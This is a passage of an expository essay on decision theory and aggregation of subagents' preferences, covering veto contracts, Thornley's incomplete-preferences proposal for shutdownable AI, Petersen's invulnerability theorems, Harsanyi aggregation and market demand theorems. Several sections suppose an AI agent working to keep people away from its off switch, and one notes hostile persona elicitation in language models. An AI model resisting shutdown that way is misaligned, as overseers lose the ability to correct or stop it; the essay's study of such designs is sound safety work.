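John and David share one pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They can each decide beforehand whether to waive the veto. Their expected utilities are:

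| Vetoes waived | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only John's | 3 | 1 |
| Only David's | 1.5 | 2.5 |

John and David are each better off waiving both vetoes than keeping both. Half the time John gives up mushroom for anchovy, and half the time David gives up anchovy for pepperoni. They get anchovy as often as before, but they now get pepperoni instead of mushroom. The contract also completes the committee's preferences, which now run from sausage through pepperoni, anchovy and mushroom to cheese.

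A simple exchange of vetoes can fail if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time. With both vetoes, David's expected utility is 2.5 and John's is 1.25. If they waive both, John's rises to 2.5 but David's falls to 2.25, because he gives up anchovy three times as often as he gains it.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John always waives his veto. A random draw when they sign decides whether David also waives his, which happens with probability *q*. David's expected utility is then 3 − 0.75*q* and John's is 1 + 1.5*q*. David gains if *q* is below 2/3, and John gains if it is above 1/6. At *q* = 1/3, they have anchovy exactly as often as before, pepperoni has again replaced mushroom, and each gains a quarter of a point, which brings David's expected utility to 2.75 and John's to 1.5.

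David wants *q* close to 1/6, and John wants it close to 2/3. They agree that some contract is better than none, but they must still bargain over which one to sign. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the committee could stay as it was if the bargaining broke down. They also suggest that an outsider could take a share of the gains in return for arranging the contract.

The general argument concerns "strongly incomplete" preferences, where the system prefers B (pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but has no preference between C (anchovy) and either of them. Raising the probability that the system swaps A for C makes C more common, and raising the probability that it swaps C for B makes C less common. Balancing these increases keeps C exactly as common as before, while B replaces some of A.

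If no three options have this pattern, the system already has a utility function. Suppose it has no preference between x and y, or between y and z. Then it can't have one between x and z, because the three options would form the pattern. The options therefore fall into groups with no preferences inside them, and numbering the groups in order of preference gives the utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences with a utility function are stable, since a system with any other preferences has a reason to change them.

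This works less well if small payments are possible. In the contract with *q* = 1/3, David keeps his veto two times out of three. The committee then prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom, has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, and can give them the same number. But adding ten cents to the pepperoni pizza would not change David's mind. Pepperoni, pepperoni with ten cents, and anchovy therefore form the pattern again, and the members would have to keep bargaining to remove it.

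### What the contract requires

John and David's choice between keeping and waiving their vetoes is a Prisoner's Dilemma. By keeping his veto, John gets 2.5 instead of 2 if David waives his, and 1.5 instead of 1 if David keeps his. The same is true of David, so the contract needs enforcement. When they hold a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John would like to back out, and if this is the only offer they will ever get, he gives up no future gains by doing so.

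They also need similar beliefs about the offers they will get. Suppose David thinks they will start with mushroom one time in ten, while John thinks half the time. If John always waives his veto, David will accept a contract only if *q* is below 2/9, and John only if *q* is above 1/2, so no contract suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible again.

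The committee can't trade away some gaps because it never receives the offer that would complete the exchange. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, David's waiver doesn't benefit John, so John has no reason to waive his own veto. Irreversible choices can create the same problem.

The members' attitude to the future is harder to make sense of, because they consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract. If they thought ahead while trading, they might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of swapping it with a vegetarian for sausage. The value of a pizza would then depend on how much time was left and what they had learned about other traders, and the contract would have to specify a whole policy. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this problem and present their argument as an intuitive sketch for others to make rigorous. They think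 this mix of short-term and long-term thinking is realistic when a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution or neural network training, shapes components that are short-sighted in use.

AI composites could fit this description. A developer who trains several components together can set their vetoes in advance and prevent them from backing out. Components from different companies, which first interact after deployment, would find it much harder to make such a contract.

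### Thornley's objection

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post partly in response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. If an AI has no preference between outcomes where someone presses its off switch and outcomes where nobody does, and small improvements to either don't change this, it has no reason to spend resources protecting the switch or pressing it. The proposal could fail if capable systems tended to complete their preferences.

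In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. He proposed another, which he called the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the agent rules out a series of trades if another available series ends with something at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses freely among the rest.

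Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the rule requires them to make the first swap. They may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. They avoid the missed gain and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Thornley argued from this that an agent can follow the Caprice Rule without completing its preferences if it can see the later trade coming. If it can't, he argued, it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell had shown only that a far-sighted designer can sometimes improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences.

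He added that even this depends on what the designer knows. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, a better version of A. The other half of the time, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, a better version of B. Whichever choice the designer builds in, the agent misses an improvement half the time. If the first situation occurs 60 per cent of the time, an agent that always chooses B misses an improvement only 40 per cent of the time, but only an agent that looks ahead can do better.

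Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will get. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they may not know whether they will get an offer of pepperoni later. He suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because their decision trees were small, and pointed out that the agents in those examples never actively preferred to keep their gaps.

Thornley answered that the committee can treat the first swap as a gamble. If pepperoni will be offered next half the time, and the committee would always take it, swapping mushroom for anchovy is an even gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. The gamble is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, while mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so they should swap. If the pepperoni offer were less likely, John would prefer to keep the mushroom pizza. The committee would then have no preference, and neither choice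 would be a mistake by its own standards.

This answer works better for a single agent than for a committee. After the first swap, the Caprice Rule allows David to stop at anchovy, which would leave John with 1 instead of 2. John has a reason to make the first swap only if he expects the second to follow more than half the time, so he would still want a contract.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen formalised the defence of incomplete preferences by proving that agents can be invulnerable without completing their preferences. An invulnerable agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Agents can achieve this by following his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent finds the plans that are acceptable at the moment of choice, discards any that were previously worse than another of them, and chooses any plan that remains. Petersen doesn't require preferences to be fully transitive,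 only that no cycle contains a strict preference.

He proved versions of this result for different ways of planning. For an agent that reasons backwards from what it would do later, the result holds under uncertainty in general. For an agent that repeatedly picks its favourite plan from its current position, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A third kind of agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later prefer to deviate.

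Sticking to a plan matters in the example where John and David get only one offer. Before they know which pizza they will start with, the plan of keeping both vetoes is worse for both of them than waiving both. An agent with their two utility functions would therefore reject that plan, but could choose any of the other three in the table. Once it holds a mushroom pizza and can get only anchovy, keeping the mushroom is no longer worse by both functions. If the agent reconsidered then, it could refuse the swap. Had it started with anchovy, it could likewise refuse the other swap.

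Under one of the three permitted plans, only John waives his veto. That gives him 1, less than the 1.5 he gets if both keep their vetoes, so he would never agree to it. In the discussion of his post, Petersen stressed that his theorems don't rely on subagents, and that a group of agents is different from a single agent whose preferences have gaps. The theorems refute the general claim that a system must maximize a utility function to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards, but they don't establish whether the members of a committee would accept the rule.

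Petersen also asked whether an agent that followed his rule for long enough would end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it turns down pepperoni in favour of anchovy, and then someone unexpectedly offers it mushroom. It has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, but the rule forbids the swap because it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. The new offer has in effect filled one gap in its preferences. Petersen proved that this does not happen unless new options appear, at least in decision trees without chance events. If new options do appear, and the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare only options in the same class, the number of options it can still choose freely among is always at least the number of classes.

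One can also tell such an agent from a utility maximizer by offering it different menus. Suppose it has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, even when a coin is added to either one. From anchovy, pepperoni, and pepperoni with a coin, it may choose anchovy or pepperoni with a coin. A utility function that scores those two equally can explain this. But the same function predicts that the agent will always choose anchovy with a coin from a menu of anchovy, anchovy with a coin, and pepperoni with a coin, whereas the agent may still choose pepperoni with a coin.

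### The dispute since 2023

Wentworth replied that Petersen had only moved the problem to the start. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If it happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, it might then work to keep people away from the switch. Wentworth asked whether the gap in its preferences would still show in the agent's behavior, and in particular whether it would refuse to spend resources on changing the state of the switch.

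Petersen answered that the agent has no reason to favour one permitted plan over another, and that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements meant to stop the agent from interfering with the switch. But he had not yet analysed an agent that met all these requirements and followed his rule, so he could not say exactly how it would behave. Both could be right by the standards used here. The agent could look coherent in any single run but have no single ranking that explained all its runs, like the delivery firm that picks one planner at random each morning.

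The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has defended a money pump argument for completeness, objects to any rule that takes past options into account. Suppose an agent has swapped A for B, and someone now offers it a slightly worse version of A. Gustafsson thinks the agent has no reason to refuse, because none of its remaining options is better and it is irrelevant that it could once have had A. His objection is to calling such a rule rational, so a developer could still build an agent that remembers what it has turned down. The objection would matter more if the agent could revise its own rules and came to agree with Gustafsson.

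In his exchange with Wentworth, Thornley had already conceded a related weakness, which he called a serious limitation. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, because if they changed, it would make choices it now thinks are worse. Filling a gap in its preferences need not lead to such choices, so the agent may not mind if someone fills it. Thornley hoped to overcome this by training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but he did not want to rely on that.

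Thornley was still developing his approach to shutdown in 2025. In May 2026, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* cited a rule based on past choices as a way for agents to avoid sure losses without complete preferences. The paper adds no new proof and mostly discusses which kinds of agent developers will find easiest to train and most useful to deploy. That question also matters for Wentworth and Lorell's argument, because they had suggested that training could complete an agent's preferences even if the agent would not choose to complete them. Thornley accepted in 2023 that training might make this hard to avoid, and said he was still working out how serious an obstacle it was.

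## What is proved about groups that disagree on facts, risk or timing

A designer who knows how each component ranks gambles, and not just sure outcomes, can build a fully coherent composite. John Harsanyi proved the central theorem in 1955. As Mongin (1994) states it, suppose that every component and the composite rank gambles by expected utility, and that the composite is indifferent between two gambles whenever every component is. The composite's utility function is then a weighted sum of the components' utility functions, plus a constant:

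*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

The proof is short. If two gambles give every component the same expected utility, the composite is indifferent between them, so its expected utility depends only on theirs. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages the expected utilities of each component and of the composite. A function that preserves averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. Stronger versions of the Pareto condition make the weights positive.

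Suppose each of the three route planners minimizes its average minutes, litres or accidents, and we scale its utilities so that its best route has 1 and its worst has 0:

| | Motorway | Town | Coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time planner | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fuel planner | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Accident planner | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

With equal weights the firm ranks the coast road first, the motorway second and the town route last, and the cycle is gone.

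This escapes Arrow's theorem because the sum uses information that Arrow's conditions exclude. If we replace the time planner with the one that has a 52-minute deadline, the town route's time utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This raises the route's total to 1.9 and puts it first, although all the planners' rankings of the three routes stay the same.

Knowing how each planner ranks gambles isn't enough to escape Arrow's conclusion. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it survives if a rule can use such information but can't compare one voter's utilities with another's. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it concerns a single set of components with fixed preferences, so, unlike a general rule, it doesn't have to specify how the weights would change for a different set. One general rule rescales every component's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as in the table. *Bayesian social aggregation*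 (2024) credits a version of it to Brandl in 2021. This rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a mountain road that takes 100 minutes, uses 7 litres and has 5 accidents per million trips would stretch the time planner's scale, raising the town route's score to 1.83 and leaving the motorway's at 1.6. The town route would then overtake the motorway, even though the mountain road itself comes last.

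The theorem doesn't fix the weights either. Mongin (2010) considers extra conditions that narrow them down. Treating all members alike gives a symmetric formula, and another condition allows comparisons of utility differences between members. In this example, doubling the time planner's weight puts the motorway first, while doubling the fuel planner's weight puts the town route first.

### Disagreement about facts

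Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's components all face the same gambles, so they must agree on the probabilities. Components with different training data or sensors will often disagree about them.

Suppose the firm can send a van on a new route without knowing whether a bridge is open. If it is, the van takes a steep short cut, which saves time but burns fuel. If it is closed, the van takes a flat detour, which does the opposite. Compared with staying at the depot, the planners' utilities change as follows:

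| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Time planner | +1 | −2 |
| Fuel planner | −2 | +1 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 |

The time planner assigns probability 0.9 to the bridge being open, and the fuel planner assigns 0.1. If they go, the time planner gains 1 if the bridge is open and loses 2 if it is closed, while the fuel planner's payoffs are the reverse. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both prefer to go. But the equal-weight sum of their payoffs is −1 whether the bridge is open or closed, so a composite that uses this sum refuses to go, whatever probability it assigns to the bridge being open.

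Unequal weights do not remove the conflict, though it may take a larger possible loss to produce it. If the firm adopts the time planner's probability of 0.9 and gives that planner 80 per cent of the weight, it accepts this trip. But if the possible loss rises from 2 to 8, each planner still expects to gain 0.1 while the firm expects to lose 1.34. At a probability of 0.9, any weight on the fuel planner produces the same conflict if the possible loss is below 9 but close enough to it.

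*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that if a group meets three conditions, it can pool its members' beliefs only by copying one member's. The group must derive its probabilities only from the members' probabilities and its utilities only from their utilities, adopt any probabilities the members all share, and never choose an option when every member prefers another.

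In most cases, the problem remains even if the group's beliefs can also depend on its members' utilities. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) proves this in Leonard Savage's framework, where an agent's preferences among actions reveal both its probabilities and its utilities. With a weak Pareto condition and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules remain, and with a strong one there are none. The main restriction is that no member's probabilities or utilities are a weighted combination of the others', and without it compromises may exist. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had reached a similar conclusion for two agents in 1989. If the two differ in both probabilities and utilities, then under mild conditions the only expected-utility preferences that respect everything they agree on are those of one agent or the other.

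### Is the agreement worth respecting?

Gilboa and colleagues reply that the Pareto condition is at fault. In their example, two gentlemen consider a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because their disagreements about values and facts cancel out. Mongin (2016) had named this "spurious unanimity" in a paper he wrote in 1997. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that the duel should be called off.

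They therefore apply Harsanyi's condition only to options whose outcome probabilities all members agree on. They prove that an expected-utility group meets this restricted condition exactly when its utility function and its probabilities are each a linear combination of the members'. The firm could then give the bridge a probability of 0.5, use equal weights and stay at the depot.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test that counts unanimity only if some single belief could justify the choice for everyone. The bridge trip fails this test because the time planner needs a probability above 2/3 and the fuel planner needs one below 1/3. If the possible loss were 0.5 instead of 2, both would accept the trip at a probability of 0.5, so their agreement would count even though neither planner holds that belief.

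Even agreement on probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* discusses "complementary ignorance", where members agree only because each lacks what another knows. Suppose the bridge is open exactly when two signals show the same colour, and each planner sees only one signal. Both may put the probability that the bridge is open at 1/2, although together they have enough information to be certain. The restricted Pareto condition would still require the firm to follow the planners.

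A composite can also hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier result for this case by Danan and colleagues, based on a Pareto condition that applies only when members don't disagree about the value of the relevant outcomes. The composite's utilities must again be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and each distribution in its set must be a weighted average of distributions that its members consider possible.

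Averaging beliefs can also make a group's decision depend on whether it averages before or after its members learn something new. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) adds a third possibility to the duel, that the second man has a better weapon, and then supposes both men learn that he doesn't. With equal weights, the group starts out against the duel. If it averages the men's updated probabilities, the expected utility of fighting is −0.19 and it still refuses. If it instead updates its old average by Bayes' rule, the expected utility is 0.08 and it fights. The group therefore can't reliably carry out a plan it made before the news.

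Dietrich proves that essentially one kind of rule avoids this. The group adds its members' utilities as Harsanyi did. To get its probability for each state, it raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across states. The proof requires more than two states, a continuity condition, and a Pareto condition that applies only when members share all their beliefs. Such a group maximizes expected utility and updates correctly, so a composite can be coherent even when its members disagree about facts, but it will sometimes reject what all of them want.

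### Letting the better forecaster win

The owners of a shared AI system may not accept such refusals, because they can build separate systems instead. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what policy two owners should choose if they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He looks for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning no other policy is better for both owners when each judges by their own beliefs.

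In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing.

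No robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can do this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever the colour. If her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts the cake in half, and if it is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but one owner still gets at most half whichever the robot picks.

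Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal, observing a red cake shifts the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, which is enough to give her the whole cake. If the owners share beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes and the result reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

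The robot's goals would appear to drift over time towards those of the better forecaster, so it has no fixed utility function over ways of dividing the cake. But it is coherent over a larger set of outcomes. Critch shows that its policy maximizes expected utility in an imaginary world where a hidden coin decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utility function counts.

The bet also needs enforcement, because once the cake looks green, Alice would rather return to sharing, just as John and David each had a reason to back out of their contract. Critch lists other gaps, including the owners' incentive to misreport their beliefs. His result applies when the owners must all consent, which gives them good reason to ask for such bets. The argument about spurious unanimity applies to a designer who wants the composite to do well by a single best estimate of the facts, and who therefore has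 no reason to let it settle bets this way.

### Judgments that contradict each other

Groups can also become inconsistent about the facts themselves. Suppose three models vote on whether a van can cross the bridge, which it can do only if the bridge is open and the van is light enough:

| | Bridge open | Van light enough | Van can cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second model | Yes | No | No |
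| Third model | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, and its usual form involves three judges who decide a contract case. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting threshold can't solve it. They considered rules for two or more members that meet these conditions:

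- The rule works for every combination of complete and consistent judgments.
- It treats all members alike.
- It decides each proposition only from the members' judgments on that proposition, by the same standard for all propositions.
- Its verdicts are always complete and consistent.

No rule meets all four if the propositions include two unrelated ones and their conjunction.

The firm could let the models vote on each condition and derive the conclusion from the results, which breaks the third requirement. But if there is another condition, that the toll has been paid, and each model rejects a different one of the three conditions, every condition still passes by two votes to one. The firm then sends the van across even though all three models conclude that it can't cross.

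One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Individual rationality needn't generalize* objects to rounding each vote to true or false before drawing conclusions from it. The averages support this objection. The shares of models that accept the three statements in the table are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are consistent as probabilities and become contradictory only when the firm rounds them. A composite can avoid the dilemma by acting on probabilities, unless it must publish a list of yes-or-no findings.

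### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967, arguing that a fair group shouldn't maximize expected utility. Suppose two vans, each with its own scheduling agent, need the only free charging point, which is worth 1 to whichever gets it. The composite is indifferent between the vans. Diamond's argument is that it could still prefer to toss a coin, because that gives both vans a chance.

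A weighted sum can't capture this preference for the toss, since with equal weights the sum equals 1 whether the first van charges, the second van charges, or a toss decides. The preference also violates independence, which requires that if charging the second van is at least as good as charging the first, then charging the second for certain is at least as good as an even gamble between the two.

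The preference that led to the toss also causes trouble after it. If the first van wins, the composite still prefers giving both vans another chance to charging the first, so it would pay a small fee to toss again, and again after that. It can stop if it remembers that both vans have already had their chance. We could also follow Broome and count "the first van charges after a fair toss" as a separate outcome from "the first van charges without one". The composite's preferences then fit expected utility again, but over a longer list of outcomes than the vans' own agents care about.

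### Impatient and patient members

Members who differ only in patience can make a group change its plans. Suppose one component multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay and another by 0.5. The first always waits a day to get 14 instead of 10, since 14 × 0.9 = 12.6. The second never does, since 14 × 0.5 = 7. The composite averages their valuations:

| Choice | Value of 10 | Value of 14 |
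|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 14 tomorrow | 10 | 9.8 |
| 10 tomorrow or 14 the day after | 7 | 7.42 |

If the rewards start tomorrow, the composite plans to wait for 14. When tomorrow comes, it faces the first choice and takes 10. It has this bias towards the present because a delay that starts today greatly lowers the impatient component's utility, while one that starts next week hardly changes it.

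*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proved that when members have different discount factors and consume the same stream of rewards, any way of combining their utility functions, not just averaging, must be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Voting leads to cycles unless the available streams are severely restricted. In a laboratory experiment, people chose for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

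Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the theorem conflates separate properties. A group is time-consistent if it sticks to a plan it once thought best, and time-invariant if it judges delays the same way whatever the date. They accept that the group can't treat a delay tomorrow like the same delay today, but show that it can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance.

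In the example, the composite can keep evaluating everything from the first day. On the second day it still compares 7 with 7.42, so it waits. In effect it now weights the patient and impatient members in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, and after ten days the patient member has 99.7 per cent of the weight. As with Critch's robot, the composite can keep to its plan only by shifting weight between its members. The impatient member would want to evaluate from the current day each morning instead.

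### When every member can gain

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) examines when components would benefit from forming a composite. It models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both the agent's expectations and its preferences. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A composite's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's model. Converting that sum back into probabilities gives logarithmic pooling, the multiplication rule that Dietrich derived for beliefs. A member gains if its expected utility is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

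With three outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose two components both give the motorway 80 per cent. The first gives the town route 19 per cent and the coast road 1 per cent, and the second swaps those two figures. With equal weights, the composite gives the motorway 90.2 per cent and each of the others 4.9 per cent. Each component's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because the gain from choosing their shared favourite more often outweighs the loss from choosing its least favourite more often.

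With only two outcomes, two components can't both gain from combining. The composite's probability for the first outcome lies between theirs. This is lower than one component's probability, so that component gains only if its own probability was below one half. It is higher than the other's, so the other gains only if its own was above one half. These conditions can't both hold, because the higher of the two probabilities would have to be below one half and the lower one above it.

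Lee and colleagues also prove that linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities, can never make every member better off. They compare it to picking one member at random to decide, as the firm did when it chose a planner each morning. In the three-route example, averaging leaves the motorway at 80 per cent but gives each component's least favourite route 10 per cent, and both components' expected utility falls to −0.81. The difference between linear and logarithmic pooling matters for real ensembles because a network that adds its parts' scores before converting them to probabilities pools logarithmically.

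Logarithmic pooling makes shared gains possible but doesn't guarantee them. Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights benefits everyone. An agent that spreads its probability evenly can't gain, because every outcome has the same utility for it. A component can also gain from joining while one of its subcomponents loses.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model towards a helpful persona makes a hostile one easier to elicit. They prove that if a composite gives more weight to one persona while its overall behaviour stays almost the same, it must either take weight from similar personas or give more weight to an opposing one. The proof relies on the overall behaviour staying almost the same, so the theorem doesn't apply to training that changes it substantially. They also note that the components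 in their theory need not correspond to any persona or circuit that researchers could find inside a trained model.

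## Why a market need not act like a single trader

Each trader in a market has some wealth and decides what to buy and sell at the going prices. The composite's outputs are the prices and the total amount of each good that the traders demand. A good's price rises when traders demand more of it than there is and falls when they demand less. The market is in equilibrium when demand equals supply for every good.

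Suppose the delivery firm gives its time planner and its fuel planner money to spend on motorway passes and battery charging. The time planner always spends 90 per cent of its money on passes, and the fuel planner 10 per cent. Both are coherent. The time planner, for instance, maximizes 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y*, where *x* is its number of passes and *y* its units of charging. Outside suppliers sell both goods at €1 a unit, and the planners have €100 between them:

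| Time planner has | Fuel planner has | Total spent on passes | Total spent on charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €20 | €72 + €2 = €74 | €26 |
| €20 | €80 | €18 + €8 = €26 | €74 |

Prices and total income are the same in both rows. A single trader with a fixed utility function could make both sets of purchases only if it were exactly indifferent between them, and small price changes rule out that indifference. If charging costs 90 cents a unit in the first row, the planners buy 74 passes and 28.9 units of charging, although 28.9 passes and 74 units would have cost only €95.50. If passes cost 90 cents each in the second row, they buy 28.9 passes and 74 units, although 74 passes and 28.9 units would have cost only €95.50. In each case, the planners as a group pass up a cheaper bundle that they buy in the other case.

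Betting can cause this change in wealth. Suppose each planner starts with €50, and they bet on whether a bridge is open. The time planner thinks the probability that it is open is 0.8, the fuel planner thinks it is 0.2, and each divides its money between the two outcomes in those proportions. The time planner ends up with €80 if the bridge is open and €20 if it is closed. The next day the bridge may not matter to any delivery, but its state the day before still determines whether the market spends €74 or €26 on passes.

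Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that a market's preferences depend on its history, because prices can return to earlier levels while wealth remains distributed differently among the traders. The market has no preference between two distributions of wealth, because its traders never give each other money for nothing. It resists money pumps for the same reason as the veto committee. But it can accept deals that the committee would reject, because the traders who gain can compensate those who would lose.

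### When the distribution of wealth doesn't matter

In 1953, the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on prices and total income. For this to hold, each trader's demand for a good must rise with the trader's income along a straight line, and the lines for different traders must be parallel (Jackson and Yariv, 2018, *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*). This means that every trader must spend an extra euro in the same way.

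The planners would meet this condition if the time planner always bought 20 passes first, the fuel planner always bought 20 units of charging first, and each then split its remaining money equally between the two goods. At €1 a unit, they would buy 50 passes in total whichever of them had €80. This works only while each has at least €20. A trader with no money buys nothing, so if the condition has to hold at every income, all the lines start from the same point. Parallel lines that share a point are the same line, so the traders must have identical preferences and buy goods in the same proportions at every income. The main exception is when every trader puts each extra euro into the same good, such as savings. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) conclude in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* that Gorman's representative agent "almost never exists".

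A market can also be coherent if the traders' shares of total income never change. Economists have known since around 1960 that such a market has a representative agent if each trader buys goods in the same proportions however rich it is, even if those proportions differ between traders. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that the logarithm of this agent's lowest cost for one unit of utility, at given prices, is the average of the traders' own logarithms, weighted by income share. If the time planner has 80 per cent of the income, the representative agent spends 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent of its money on passes at any prices, but if the time planner has 20 per cent, the market has a different representative agent, which spends 26 per cent.

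The representative agent can also be a different kind of agent from the traders. Suppose each trader regards two brands of battery as interchangeable and buys only the one it judges better value. Each trader switches brands abruptly at some price ratio, but if these ratios differ between traders, a large market switches gradually.

Jackson and Yariv prove another impossibility theorem, this time for a requirement stronger than coherence. The representative agent's utility function must come from the same family as the traders' own, and when each trader consumes its own goods, only linear utility functions meet this requirement. Their example is people who share a reward and whose risk aversion, relative to the size of the reward, is constant. If two such people have risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, the equally weighted sum of their utilities has risk aversion of 0.5 for a reward of 1 but about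 0.24 for a reward of 100. The sum is still a fixed utility function, so a group that maximized it would be coherent, but an economist who assumed the group had constant risk aversion would predict its choices wrongly.

### What the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem leaves open

Traders usually get their income by selling things, so a change in prices redistributes wealth. Suppose the time planner owns 50 passes, the fuel planner owns 50 units of charging, and a pass and a unit of charging each cost €1. Each planner has half the total wealth, and together they spend half of that total on passes. If the price of a pass rises to €4, the time planner's share of the wealth rises to 80 per cent, and together the planners would spend 74 per cent of the total on passes.

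In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that effects like this can produce almost any pattern of total demand. A trader's excess demand for a good is the amount it wants minus the amount it owns. If all traders have well-behaved preferences, their total excess demand has three properties:

- It changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value is zero at any prices, because each trader spends exactly what its own goods are worth.
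- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) gives Debreu's version of the theorem. For any function of prices with these three properties, and any minimum price above zero, however small, some finite group of traders has exactly that function as its total excess demand whenever all prices are above the minimum. Each trader starts with some of every good, always prefers more to less, and prefers mixtures to extremes. The traders' individual coherence therefore doesn't restrict the market's behaviour at those prices beyond these three properties.

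The theorem leaves open how many equilibria a market has. *Market Excess Demand Functions* (Sonnenschein, 1972) had already shown that, within a range of prices, excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial. For example, it could be −(*p* − 1)(*p* − 2)(*p* − 3), where *p* is the good's price relative to another. Demand then equals supply at prices of 1, 2 and 3. If the price rises whenever demand exceeds supply and falls whenever supply exceeds demand, it settles at 1 from any start below 2 and at 3 from any start above 2. The same traders with the same goods can therefore reach very different outcomes.

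Making the traders more alike doesn't solve the problem. Kirman cites his 1986 result with Karl-Josef Koch that almost any pattern is still possible when all traders have the same preferences and nearly the same income. Mantel showed in 1976 that the same is true when each trader buys goods in the same proportions whatever their income. Such traders do have a representative agent if their shares of income are fixed, so the problem in their case is that price changes shift income between them.

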